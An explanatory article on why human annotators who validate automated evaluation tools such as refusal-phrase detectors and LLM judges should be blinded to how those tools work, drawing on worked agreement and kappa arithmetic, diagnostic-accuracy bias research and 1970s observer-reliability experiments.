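# Blinding human annotators to how an automated evaluation tool works

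## What annotators can know about the tool they help to test

AI systems produce far more text than people can read, so researchers use automated tools to evaluate much of it. Some of these tools search for keywords, some are trained classifiers, and many are LLM judges, which are large language models instructed to grade the output of other models. The tool gives each output a verdict, such as "refusal" or a score from 1 to 10. To check whether the verdicts can be trusted, researchers usually compare them with labels from human annotators.

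Blinding annotators means keeping specified information from them until their labels are final. Here, that information is mainly how the tool reaches its verdicts, including its prompt, features, rules and thresholds. An informed annotator, unlike a naive one, knows these workings and may drift towards labelling as the tool would. Labels and verdicts then agree more often than they would if the annotator had judged independently, which makes the tool look better than it is. Few studies have tested this directly. There is much more evidence on annotators who saw the tool's verdicts or knew something else about the study, and it is easily mistaken for evidence about annotators who knew the tool's workings.

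### The usual validation study

A validation study starts from a construct, the property that the tool and the annotators both judge, and usually from a rubric, the written definition and scoring rules for that property. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps for LLM judges. Researchers assemble items, each with one output, instructions for rating it and the permitted answers. Several people and the LLM judge rate every item. The researchers then merge the human ratings into one reference label per item and calculate how often the judge's rating matches it.

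Guerdan and colleagues object that many items have no single correct label, because the rubric is ambiguous or because reasonable people differ. This matters for blinding too, since outside knowledge can most easily change a label when the annotator could defend either answer. Studies also often use few annotators, so what one of them knows can matter a good deal. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies, of which 13 used no human experts and the other 36 used a median of three.

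The last step, computing agreement, needs a small table of counts. The one below comes from *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long data-analysis tasks. Its annotators marked 450 answers as correct or incorrect. The LLM judge had accepted half of these answers and rejected the other half.

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 203 | 22 | 225 |
| Judge: incorrect | 9 | 216 | 225 |
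| Total | 212 | 238 | 450 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items that received the same label from both sides: (203 + 216) / 450, or 93.1%. Some of those matches would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating, from how often each side uses each label, how much agreement chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

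The judge accepted half of the answers and the humans accepted 212 of 450, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 212/450 + 0.5 × 238/450 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.931 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

Percent agreement and kappa can diverge sharply. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) used an LLM judge to sort 4.2 million training examples by whether the response delivered what was requested, and compared its verdicts with human labels. On a sample with similar numbers of compliant and noncompliant responses, agreement was 92.0% and kappa was 0.840. When they reweighted the sample to match the full corpus, where about 95% of responses comply, agreement rose to 97.2% and kappa fell to 0.439. If two labellers both answer "compliant" nearly every time, they will agree nearly every time, regardless of their skill.

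Kappa corrects only for these base rates. If an annotator adopts the tool's rule, kappa and percentage agreement both rise, and a reader can't tell why from either number.

The calculation requires the annotators and the tool to label the same outputs. If they labeled different samples, researchers could compare only totals, and the tool and the annotators might each flag 20 replies in a hundred but flag different kinds of reply. Comparing labels item by item would show this difference, but it also means that annotators see the same text as the tool, so those who know the tool's rule can apply it to each item themselves.

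### A refusal detector that looks for stock phrases

Suppose researchers want to know how often a model refuses requests. Their detector flags any reply containing a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I can't help with that" or "I'm not able to". The construct is refusal in the ordinary sense, meaning that the reply withholds what the user asked for. Such detectors are common. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) filtered replies that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", along with any reply under 50 characters. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) is longer and includes "I apologize" and "an AI language model". In that study, human judges reviewed the replies after the phrase search.

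On most replies the phrase rule and an ordinary reader will agree. They part ways on replies like these, invented for illustration:

| Request and reply | Phrase rule | Ordinary reader | Informed annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked how to fix a dishwasher: "I can't help with that in person, but here is how to replace the pump", followed by full instructions | Refusal | Not a refusal | Perhaps refusal |
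| Asked to summarise a court ruling: "Rulings are best left to a lawyer. Shall I tell you about the court's history?" | Not a refusal | Refusal | Perhaps not a refusal |
| Asked for a product review: "I can't help with that", typed with a curly apostrophe where the phrase list has a straight one | Not a refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

Many real replies resemble the dishwasher reply. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) reports that phrase matching wrongly flagged "soft refusals", in which the model complained about the request and then carried it out. Some replies of this kind are hard to classify. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), one model answered a question about bed bugs by saying that it could not give specific pest control advice, then offered general information and resources. The three authors who labelled the replies did not all agree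 on how to label it. A naive annotator has to decide such a case by asking whether the user got any real help, but an informed annotator can instead label it a refusal because it contains a phrase that the rule counts.

Replies like the one about the court ruling contain no stock phrase, so the detector misses them. Glass and Miron's written coding rules count referring the user to a professional instead of answering as noncompliance. When they ran a widely reused list of refusal phrases over their corpus, 94% of the responses that their judge had consistently marked noncompliant contained none of the phrases. That figure overstates the problem for a pure refusal detector, since their category also includes replies such as "the passage does not say", but a phrase list can still miss a lot. An informed annotator who has got used to looking for the phrases might miss a polite evasion that a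 naive reader would catch.

Kashif and colleagues found that their original search pattern missed 20 of the 91 refusals in one dataset only because of curly apostrophes. Hardly any annotator would notice the apostrophe. Someone who knows the rule would recognise "I can't help with that" and label the reply a refusal, against the tool's verdict. Annotators who know how the tool works may therefore apply its rule as they understand it, but they don't reproduce faults in the code.

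Annotators can also be biased against the tool. An annotator who thinks the phrase list is crude may look for its mistakes and label doubtful cases against it, which would lower the measured agreement.

### Six kinds of knowledge

An annotator may know the tool's verdict on an item, its reasons for that verdict, how the tool works, which system wrote the output, the study's hypothesis, and how the researchers selected the items. When researchers describe annotators as "blind", they mostly mean that the annotators did not see the verdicts. Some researchers hide more than the verdicts, but the word "blind" is poor evidence that the annotators did not know how the tool works.

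Hiding the verdict guards against anchoring, in which a value or label seen beforehand influences a later judgement. An annotator who sees "refusal" beside the dishwasher reply may find it harder to call the reply helpful. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a case where the rater was a language model. The prompt for each item included the average score of a human group. An audit concluded that this number raised the model's ratings and made the later comparison with the same group partly circular.

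Showing annotators a tool's reasons along with its verdict gives them an argument for agreeing with it. In *RITE* (2026), a study of e-commerce agents, participants first labelled outputs blind and locked their labels, and the interface then revealed the automatic labels with their rationales. Participants accepted 84% of one kind of automatic label and 89% of the other. *RITE* does not treat those figures as independent evidence of accuracy, because the rationales may have swayed the answers. Reasons also reveal how the tool works. An annotator who reads "flagged for the phrase 'I can't help with that'" on one item knows the rule for every later item.

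Studies are much less strict about hiding how the tool works. *Tiny Moves* (2026) describes its annotation as "strictly blinded" because the raters saw neither each other's labels nor the judge's, yet it gave them the exact prompt that the LLM judge received. The *LongDS-Bench* annotators also saw the judge's instructions but not its scores or rationales. Sharing the text helps ensure that annotators and the judge assess the same construct. But an LLM judge's prompt is both its rubric and part of how it works, so annotators who are given the rubric also learn some of the workings. A phrase list for detecting refusals doesn't have this problem, because researchers can fully define refusal without mentioning any phrase on the list.

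Annotators who know which system wrote an output can form expectations about it, for instance that a model known for caution has refused again. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) therefore hid the model's identity along with the judge's label and reasoning. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) did the same, though its annotators also worked from the judge's criteria.

Annotators are hardest to blind to the hypothesis when they are the researchers. For *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), an author labelled all 50 items with the judge's own rubric, and the paper calls the annotation blind. The main annotator for *CompOrca* did not see the judge's votes but had written both the judge's prompt and the coding rules for the human labels. A volunteer new to the project relabelled 150 of the responses and agreed with that author on 96.7%. This is only partly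 reassuring because both people followed the same coding rules, and Glass and Miron claim only that the agreement shows consistent application of the definition. The plan in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) is stricter and bars the author from labelling, but the paper appeared before anyone had collected the labels.

How the items were selected is the easiest of the six to overlook. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that annotators who learn the expected ratio of two classes, say one to nine, may adjust their labels to fit it. Validation studies often select items based on the tool's verdicts. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tested judges that look for signs that a model knows it is being evaluated, and used human raters to review 72 transcripts that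 at least one judge had flagged. A rater who knew this would have reason to expect such signs in every transcript.

Asking annotators to review items a second time can reveal even more. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) returned to the annotator the 13 outputs on which the annotator and the classifier had disagreed. When labels are yes-or-no, anyone who works out that selection rule can infer the classifier's verdict on each returned item without being shown it. Some studies guard against such leaks. *The Personalization Mirage* shuffled its items so that their order gave no hint of the judge's labels, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gave annotators no cue to the make-up of a batch.

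### Older names for the problem

The same difficulty arises in medical studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a new test (the index test) with an established one (the reference standard). The index test corresponds to the automated tool and the reference standard to the human labels. Review bias is the error that arises when the person reading either test knows the result of the other. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call it diagnostic review bias when the person reading the reference standard knows the index result. That reader may search harder for disease after a positive index test, and an annotator who sees the tool's verdict is in the same position.

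Conversely, the result of the reference standard can influence the reading of the index test, which Pavlou and colleagues call information bias. A finished program does not use the human labels, but its developers can, for example by adding phrases to the refusal list after they have seen which replies the annotators marked. Pavlou and colleagues similarly warn that researchers who choose a cutoff after seeing the data can overstate a test's performance, especially in small studies.

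Incorporation bias occurs when the index test forms part of the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of scans used to detect faulty shunts, which drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after seeing the same scans. The refusal study would have this bias if the researchers used the detector's output to settle disagreements between annotators.

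Psychologists who study hiring speak of criterion contamination. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decision making after learning that the employee did very well on a reasoning test. The rating may then reflect the test score as much as the work, and the test will seem to predict performance. More broadly, the term covers anything extraneous that enters the standard of comparison.

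Only that broader sense clearly includes an annotator who knows how the tool works, because such an annotator has seen no results. How much the distinction matters depends on the tool. An annotator who knows a phrase list can predict nearly every verdict, so findings about annotators who saw verdicts should carry over fairly well. An LLM judge's verdicts are much harder to predict from its prompt. Glass and Miron ran the same judge five times over their corpus and found that, for each run, between 52% and 60% of the responses marked noncompliant were not marked noncompliant in at least one other run. An annotator who had memorised the prompt could not have predicted many of those verdicts.

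## How knowledge of the tool changes measured agreement

An annotator who only occasionally falls back on the tool's rule can still raise measured agreement noticeably. The worked examples below show by how much, using figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not to estimate how real annotators behave.

### An annotator who sometimes applies the rule

Suppose a naive annotator would agree with the tool on a share A of the outputs. An informed annotator applies the tool's rule with probability a, and so gives the tool's verdict, and otherwise judges exactly as the naive annotator would. Agreement is certain whenever the annotator applies the rule and stays at A the rest of the time, so overall it becomes

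a + (1 − a)A

If a naive annotator agrees with the tool on 80 of 100 outputs (A = 0.80), they disagree on 20. An annotator who applies the tool's rule to a random quarter of the outputs (a = 0.25) removes a quarter of those disagreements, which leaves 15 and raises agreement to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.85.

Kappa rises in the same way if the human and the tool flag the same share of outputs. Applying the rule then leaves the annotator's share of flags unchanged, so the agreement expected by chance, C, doesn't change either. The new agreement exceeds C by

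a(1 − C) + (1 − a)(A − C)

and dividing by 1 − C, as the definition of kappa requires, gives a + (1 − a)κ. A naive kappa of 0.60 becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70. If the two sides flag different shares, this formula is no longer exact, but kappa still goes up.

### An annotator who applies the rule only to doubtful outputs

Few annotators would consult the tool's rule when an output's label is obvious, so a more realistic model divides 200 outputs into 140 clear ones and 60 doubtful ones. A naive annotator matches the tool on 95% of the clear outputs and 50% of the doubtful ones. An informed annotator also matches it on 95% of the clear outputs, but uses the rule to label half of the doubtful ones. Those 30 labels all match the tool's, as do 15 of the other 30.

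| | Outputs | Naive annotator matches the tool | Informed annotator matches the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 140 | 133 (95%) | 133 (95%) |
| Doubtful | 60 | 30 (50%) | 45 (75%) |
| Total | 200 | 163 (81.5%) | 178 (89%) |

The whole gain in agreement comes from the borderline outputs, so its size depends on how many of them the sample contains. Agreement would rise from 50% to 75% if researchers had deliberately collected 200 borderline outputs, and would not change if all 200 were clear.

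### Why extra annotators are no safeguard

Researchers often take high agreement between annotators as a sign that the labels are sound. On the doubtful outputs, two naive annotators who each match the tool half the time, independently of one another, agree with each other on 50%. Two informed annotators each match the tool on 75%. If each separately picks which outputs to settle by the rule, they agree on 62.5%, because they give the same label when both match the tool (0.75 × 0.75) or both depart from it (0.25 × 0.25). If they settle the same 30 outputs by the rule, they agree on 75%. Either way, annotators who share knowledge of the tool will look more consistent, and researchers cannot tell from the agreement figure alone whether that consistency reflects a shared understanding of the construct.

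A majority vote widens the gap between informed and naive annotators. On the doubtful outputs, a single naive annotator matches the tool 50% of the time, and so does the majority of three. If three informed annotators each match it 75% of the time, their majority matches it 84% of the time. Voting cancels errors that differ from person to person, but the informed annotators all lean toward the tool's answer.

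LLM judges show a similar problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. Its formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation, so the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The experiment did not study people who knew how a tool worked, or identify why the models' errors overlapped, but the formula can be applied to people too. If the tool is right on half of the doubtful outputs, the informed annotators' errors on those outputs have a correlation of 0.25, and three annotators are equivalent to two independent ones.

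### An annotator who looks for the tool's mistakes

An informed annotator who distrusts the tool lowers measured agreement. If this annotator contradicts the tool on half of the 60 doubtful outputs and judges the rest independently, only 15 of the 60 judgments match the tool's, and total agreement falls to 148 out of 200, or 74%. Two such annotators still agree with each other on 62.5% of the doubtful outputs, because they tend to disagree with the tool on the same outputs.

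Some of those departures may be correct, since a person who knows where a tool fails can catch mistakes that a naive annotator overlooks. But that person checks for some kinds of error more than others. For example, someone who rereads every reply containing a stock refusal phrase will find the detector's false alarms but not the refusals that lack such a phrase.

The two tendencies can also cancel out. If annotators apply the rule to a quarter of the doubtful outputs and contradict it on another quarter, agreement returns to 163 out of 200, even though they labeled half of the doubtful outputs based on what they knew about the tool. Equal agreement rates for informed and naive annotators would therefore not prove that the knowledge had no effect.

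### Comparing two tools

The bias does the most damage when researchers use one set of labels to choose between tools. Suppose annotators who do not know how either tool works would match tool X on 163 of 200 outputs and tool Y on 169. The difference comes from 60 doubtful outputs, of which X matches 30 and Y matches 36. If the annotators learn X's rule and use it on half of the doubtful outputs, X's score rises to 178. On those 30 outputs, the researchers are in effect comparing Y with X. If the two tools agree on 15 of them, and Y matches 18 of the other 30 doubtful outputs, Y's score falls to 166, which puts it 12 behind X instead of 6 ahead.

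When annotators know how tool X works, their measured agreement with another tool, Y, would fall less, or even rise, if Y usually gave the same verdicts as X. Agreement is likely to fall further for a tool that works on a different principle. Annotators who label from an LLM judge's prompt may therefore bias a comparison between the judge and a keyword search in the judge's favour.

Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated the equivalent problem for medical tests. The estimated difference in accuracy between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with those of the reference standard and the other's did not. Otherwise the bias could be fairly small. Comparisons expressed as odds ratios were inaccurate even when the errors were uncorrelated.

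### When the human labels are wrong too

So far the question has been how well the tool matches a naive annotator. Researchers often want to know how often the tool is right, and then the annotators' own mistakes also matter. In medical terms, the human labels are an imperfect reference standard. Statisticians have long studied what happens when a test and an imperfect reference make the same errors. Their results were not developed for annotators who know how a tool works, but they cover shared errors of any origin, such as two tests both missing a mild infection.

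The basic result dates from a 1985 paper by Vacek, which Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, restate. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sensitivities of two tests, meaning the share of diseased people that each one detects. If the errors are independent, both tests detect a diseased person with probability S₁S₂. If they are not, the probability is

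S₁S₂ + cov

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two tests succeed and fail on the same people. The probability that both tests miss the disease goes up by the same amount, so the probability that they disagree falls by twice the covariance. The same holds among healthy people, with a covariance of its own.

When an annotator applies the tool's rule, their errors become correlated with the tool's. Suppose that the tool and an annotator who doesn't know the rule are each right on 80% of outputs, whichever of the two labels is correct, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree on 68% of outputs. If the annotator applies the rule to a quarter of the outputs, agreement rises to 76%, but the annotator's accuracy stays at 80%.

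Both figures are below the tool's true accuracy of 80%. Independent human errors lower measured agreement, while errors shared with the tool raise it. In this example, measured agreement exceeds 80% when the annotator applies the rule more than 37.5% of the time. When an informed annotator leans towards the tool, measured agreement is therefore always higher than the tool's agreement with independent human judgement, but it may be higher or lower than the tool's accuracy.

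Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, worked through a case that shows how far apart the results can be. The simulated classifier had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80%, specificity being the share of true negatives that it labels negative. Of 1,000 cases, 100 were truly positive. Foody's counts give these results:

| Reference labels | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Agreement |
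|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% wrong, errors independent of the classifier's | 50% | 79% | 74% |
| 10% wrong, classifier makes all the same errors | 94% | 89% | 90% |

The reference labels in the last two rows are equally accurate, and only the overlap of the errors differs. Foody also tried a classifier no better than a coin toss, with reference labels that were wrong on 30% of items, all of which the classifier also got wrong. If the two classes are the same size, agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.60, the same as for the naive annotator in the first model above.

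Complete overlap is an extreme assumption. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example with a moderate correlation of 0.4 and a reference test that misses half of all infections. In that example, a test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 96%.

Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, showed that positively correlated errors always raise agreement but can bias either sensitivity or specificity up or down, depending partly on how common the condition is. For the annotator who is right on 80% of outputs and applies the rule a quarter of the time, the tool's apparent sensitivity is 54% if a tenth of the outputs truly have the property and 84% if nine-tenths do. The correct figure is 80% in both cases. The pattern is reversed for specificity.

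Real tools can also show large gaps. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% against a consensus of people reading the same images, and 47.9% against a separate three-dimensional scan, read blind. The evaluations may have differed in other ways. The obvious source of shared error here is the image, not knowledge of how the software works, because an image can hide a lesion from both the software and the dentist.

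### What can be estimated afterwards

Suppose a study has already used informed annotators. It still gives a valid estimate of how often the tool agrees with people who know its rule. What it cannot provide is a, the share of labels that the rule decided, because different values of a fit the same result. If measured agreement is 0.85 and kappa 0.70, the first model allows all of these:

| Share of labels decided by the rule (a) | Naive agreement | Naive kappa |
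|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Researchers can publish such a table as a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much reliance on the rule would overturn their conclusion. They would have to justify the range of *a* separately.

Latent-class models, a more elaborate method, have the same problem. They treat the true label as unknown and infer each labeller's error rate from the pattern of agreement among labellers. They usually assume that errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found that when two observers' errors are not independent, the model overestimates their accuracy and underestimates that of a third, independent observer. If the three labellers were the tool, an informed annotator and a naive annotator, the analysis could identify the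 naive annotator as the unreliable one.

Modelling the correlation requires more data than most validation studies have. Two labellers giving yes-or-no labels produce a four-cell table with three independent numbers. Dendukuri and Joseph count at least five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence) before adding any covariance. In their example, a stool examination found a parasitic infection in 25% of 162 refugees and a blood test found it in 77%, and either figure could be the true prevalence given the results in the table. Standard methods need at least four different tests when errors may be correlated. Dendukuri and Joseph instead use prior estimates of each test's accuracy, but warn that these assumptions still influence the answer however large the sample is.

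Some evidence suggests that the problem is often mild. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found in simulations that ignoring correlated errors generally caused little bias, and that including a covariance term worked well when it did cause bias. The correlation in those simulations came from a background characteristic that affected both tests. An annotator who applies the tool's own rule may produce a much stronger correlation.

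Correcting for known human error can even make the accuracy estimate worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives equations for recovering an LLM judge's true error rates from imperfect human labels, assuming that the human's and the judge's errors are independent given the correct answer. In the example where the annotator and the judge are each right 80% of the time and the two labels are equally common, the correction turns the naive annotator's 68% agreement into the judge's true accuracy of 80%. It turns the informed annotator's 76% agreement into an accuracy of 93%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* likewise found that every correction method it tested performed poorly when errors were correlated, as expected, since these methods assume independence.

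Alkhattab and Bokhary conclude that the reader's labels alone are not enough to estimate the overlap in errors, so the problem has to be fixed in the study's design. For informed annotators, the missing information is how naive annotators would have labelled the same outputs.

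## Experiments on observers who know the standard they will be checked against

The experiments closest to a comparison of informed and naive annotators date from the 1970s, and they checked observers against another person rather than a program. Psychologists who treated disruptive children sent observers, often undergraduates, to record what the children did, so that they could tell whether the treatment worked. To check an observer, a second person recorded the same child at the same time, and the researchers calculated how often the two records matched. Some researchers began to suspect that observers worked differently during these checks.

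### Two assessors with different rules

*Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues, 1973) reports the experiment that bears most directly on knowledge of a tool's workings. Two assessors checked the observers simultaneously, each using a different version of one behaviour code, a list of behaviours with rules for recording them. In the overt condition, the researchers told the observers which assessor would check them. In the covert condition, the observers did not know they were being checked. Because both assessors recorded throughout, the researchers could calculate each observer's agreement with the named assessor and with the other one.

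During overt checks, observers consistently agreed more with the named assessor than with the other. Both assessors had watched the same behaviour, so Romanczyk and colleagues concluded that the observers had shifted their criteria towards those of the assessor they expected to check them. During covert checks, observers agreed substantially less with both assessors and recorded less disruptive behaviour than either assessor.

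These observers had at least three months of training and experience, and the code had only nine categories, according to Taplin and Reid (1973). Their paper, *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, describes a conference version of the experiment.

Assessors can interpret even a short code differently. Wildman (1974), in *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, reproduces a nine-category code for disruptive behaviour from the same research group. Under "vocalization", observers must record any audible sound a child makes without permission, even if it doesn't seem disruptive to them. A yawn or a deliberate cough counts, but an automatic cough does not. Fiddling with a pencil is "playing" only if the child attends to the pencil and stops working. One assessor might be strict about coughs and pencils and another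 lenient, and an observer who had learned their habits could match either. In describing the Romanczyk result, Wildman says that observers seemed to adopt the assessor's idiosyncratic definitions of certain behaviours.

An assessor's version of the code corresponds to a tool's workings, and the assessor's records correspond to its verdicts. The observers closely resemble annotators who know how a tool works, but the experiment varied which standard they expected to be checked against, not whether they knew it. They could favour one assessor's criteria only if they already had some idea of both. Presumably they still had that idea during the covert checks, when agreement with both assessors fell. Knowing the rules may therefore matter less when people don't expect their work to be checked against those rules.

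### When observers think that nobody is checking

Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, had already shown that overt checks overstate observers' usual accuracy. Observers worked first under overt checks and then in a period when they believed nobody could check their accuracy, though Reid still did. Accuracy fell markedly for every observer. Taplin and Reid put the average fall at 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of covert checks. They describe the code as complex, with 33 categories, and the observers as fairly inexperienced, with a median of six hours' training. The fall in the Romanczyk experiment was larger, despite the simpler code and more experienced observers.

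*The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, by Reid and DeMaster, reports an even steeper fall. In one of its two small pilot studies, two student assistants watched 15 preschool children at free play and trained until they agreed on at least 80% of entries for three days in a row. The researchers then told them they would be watching different children, which would make any check impossible. In fact, both assistants watched the same child for part of each day. Agreement dropped from 82% on the last day of training to 27% on the next, and stayed between 23% and 42% for the following nine days.

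Taplin and Reid tested whether different instructions about checking could prevent such a fall. They hired 18 undergraduates to code videotapes of mothers with their children. Two of the researchers had coded the tapes in advance, first separately and then together, replaying the tape until they settled every disagreement, and this agreed version served as the standard. Each observer trained until she matched it on 70% of entries on two consecutive days. She then moved on to what she believed were new tapes that nobody else would code, under one of three sets of instructions:

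- No further checks would take place.
- The researchers would later check a random 20% or so of her coding sheets.
- The researchers would check her work only in sessions that they announced beforehand.

The researchers compared every session with the standard, whatever they had told the observers. Average agreement fell from 81% in the last training session to 65% in the first session after training. Taplin and Reid had expected the threat of random checks to reduce or eliminate the fall, but the three groups did not differ significantly in the size of the fall or in later performance. With only six observers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The observers who expected announced checks agreed with the standard significantly more often in those sessions than in the sessions before and after them.

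Reid and DeMaster had seen the same rise in their second pilot study, with two pairs of observers. Agreement was 76% and 72% on the two announced days and between 57% and 66% on the covert days. On the seventh covert day, all four observers happened to hear a lecture about Reid's earlier deception in a psychology course they were taking. Agreement that day rose close to the level they had reached in training, apparently because they suspected they were being checked, and dropped again the next day.

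### Care, drift and borrowed criteria

Higher agreement during announced checks has at least three possible explanations. Observers may pay more attention, which would improve their labels. Their use of the code may have drifted after training ended. Or they may have adopted the criteria of whoever is checking them. The last explanation is the one that matters for informed annotators, because adopting the checker's criteria makes a comparison with the checker less independent.

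Writers on observation use "drift" in two senses. Wildman uses it for a change over time in how strictly observers apply the categories. Taplin and Reid use it for the fall in agreement they measured, which was abrupt and then levelled off. Gradual change cannot explain an overnight drop, and it does not easily explain why agreement recovers on days when checks are announced and falls again afterwards.

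Most of these experiments compared observers with only one standard, so they cannot show whether observers became more careful or adopted the criteria behind that standard. Taplin and Reid's observers came closer to the prepared coding on days when checks were announced. They may have watched the tape more closely or remembered what the trainers liked to see, and either would raise agreement. In the pilot studies, the only standard was the other observer's record.

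The second assessor in the Romanczyk experiment makes the difference visible. Each explanation predicts a different pattern when the researchers announce a check by one named assessor:

| Explanation | Agreement with the named assessor | Agreement with the other assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Observers take more care | Rises | Rises by a similar amount |
| Observers have drifted since training | Depends on time, not on the name | Depends on time, not on the name |
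| Observers adopt the named assessor's criteria | Rises | Stays level or falls |

Romanczyk and colleagues found signs that observers both took more care when they knew they were being checked and adopted the criteria of the assessor they expected to check them. Observers agreed more with both assessors during overt checks, which extra care would predict, but they agreed most with the named assessor, which extra care alone would not explain. One assessor's criteria might be easier to match than the other's, so a replication should name each assessor in turn and test whether agreement is always highest with the named one.

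The gap between observers' agreement with the two assessors can overstate how much they inflate agreement by adopting the criteria of the assessor they expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that agreement with each assessor is 55% when observers are checked covertly, and that extra care would raise it to 65%. Observers who then adopt the named assessor's criteria might gain 6 points with that assessor and lose 4 with the other, ending at 71% and 61%. The gap is 10 points, but adopting those criteria has inflated agreement with the named assessor by only 6. To measure this inflation directly, researchers would need another group of observers who expect a check but do not know which assessor will make it.

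Wildman's own experiment was a partial second test. Sixteen undergraduates trained in pairs and then coded videotapes of nursery-school children. Wildman compared observers both within and between pairs, and announced half of the comparisons of each kind. Average agreement was 68% when observers knew of the comparison and 64% when they did not. It was 70% within pairs and 62% between them, although the pairs compared had trained by the same method. If observers deliberately match a partner's habits, announcing the comparison should raise agreement more within pairs than between them. It did, but the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

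Two people who learn a code together and discuss the hard cases can end up with their own version of it, so the higher agreement within pairs does not require deliberate matching. Wildman cites work by O'Leary and Kent in which groups of observers agreed well among themselves but differed from other groups by enough to distort the measured effect of a treatment. Those differences were unstable, so the researchers could not correct for them with a fixed adjustment for each group.

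Wildman found a similar discrepancy between two kinds of training. A graduate student trained half of the pairs, using her own ratings as the standard, and the other pairs trained themselves. Average agreement was 66% in both groups, but the pairs with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour on the same tapes. Agreement alone would not have shown that the two groups were using the code differently.

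### Expectations and feedback

Observers may also know what the researchers hope to find. This differs from knowing the checker's rules, but its effects show which kinds of judgement outside knowledge can influence. Researchers at the time already took precautions against it. Taplin and Reid, for example, told their recruits that the team could not code the tapes itself or reveal its hypotheses, because either might bias the codings towards those hypotheses.

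Lipinski (1974), in *The Effects of Expectancy and Parenthood on Observations by Parents*, trained four couples for an hour on a six-category code. After receiving a favourable description, an unfavourable one or none, the parents watched tapes that contained equal numbers of positive and negative behaviours. The descriptions did not significantly affect how many behaviours of either kind the parents recorded, but the parents' global ratings of the children were significantly more negative after an unfavourable description. The parents knew that Lipinski was assessing their accuracy, which may have kept their expectations from biasing the counts. Eight people are also too few to show that expectations never affect counts.

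The contrast makes sense if specific rules leave less room for expectations to influence observers. Deciding whether a child's chin has turned more than 90 degrees takes less interpretation than judging how the child behaved overall. For annotators, rating "harmfulness" from 1 to 10 is more like the global rating, and checking whether a reply contains the requested recipe is more like the count. However, specific rules would not protect against borrowed criteria in the same way. The observers in the Romanczyk experiment used a specific code and still shifted how they interpreted it.

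Expectations combined with feedback can also shift observers' counts. In O'Leary, Kent and Kanowitz (1975), *Shaping data collection congruent with experimental hypotheses*, four observers recorded four kinds of disruptive behaviour from videotapes labelled "baseline" and "treatment". Each behaviour occurred at matching rates in the two sets of tapes, so an accurate observer would have found no improvement. The researchers told the observers to expect a fall in two of the behaviours and gave them feedback on their records. The observers' records shifted towards the prediction, but the study does not show what the instructions or the feedback would have done alone. The parents in Lipinski's study, who had expectations but no such feedback, kept their counts steady, but they were different people using a different code.

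Annotators often get similar feedback in training, when someone corrects their practice labels and explains the corrections. If the corrections come from the tool's verdicts, or from a developer who has the tool's rule in mind, annotators can learn the rule without anyone describing it. One study mentioned earlier returned only the items on which an annotator and the tool disagreed, which could have the same effect.

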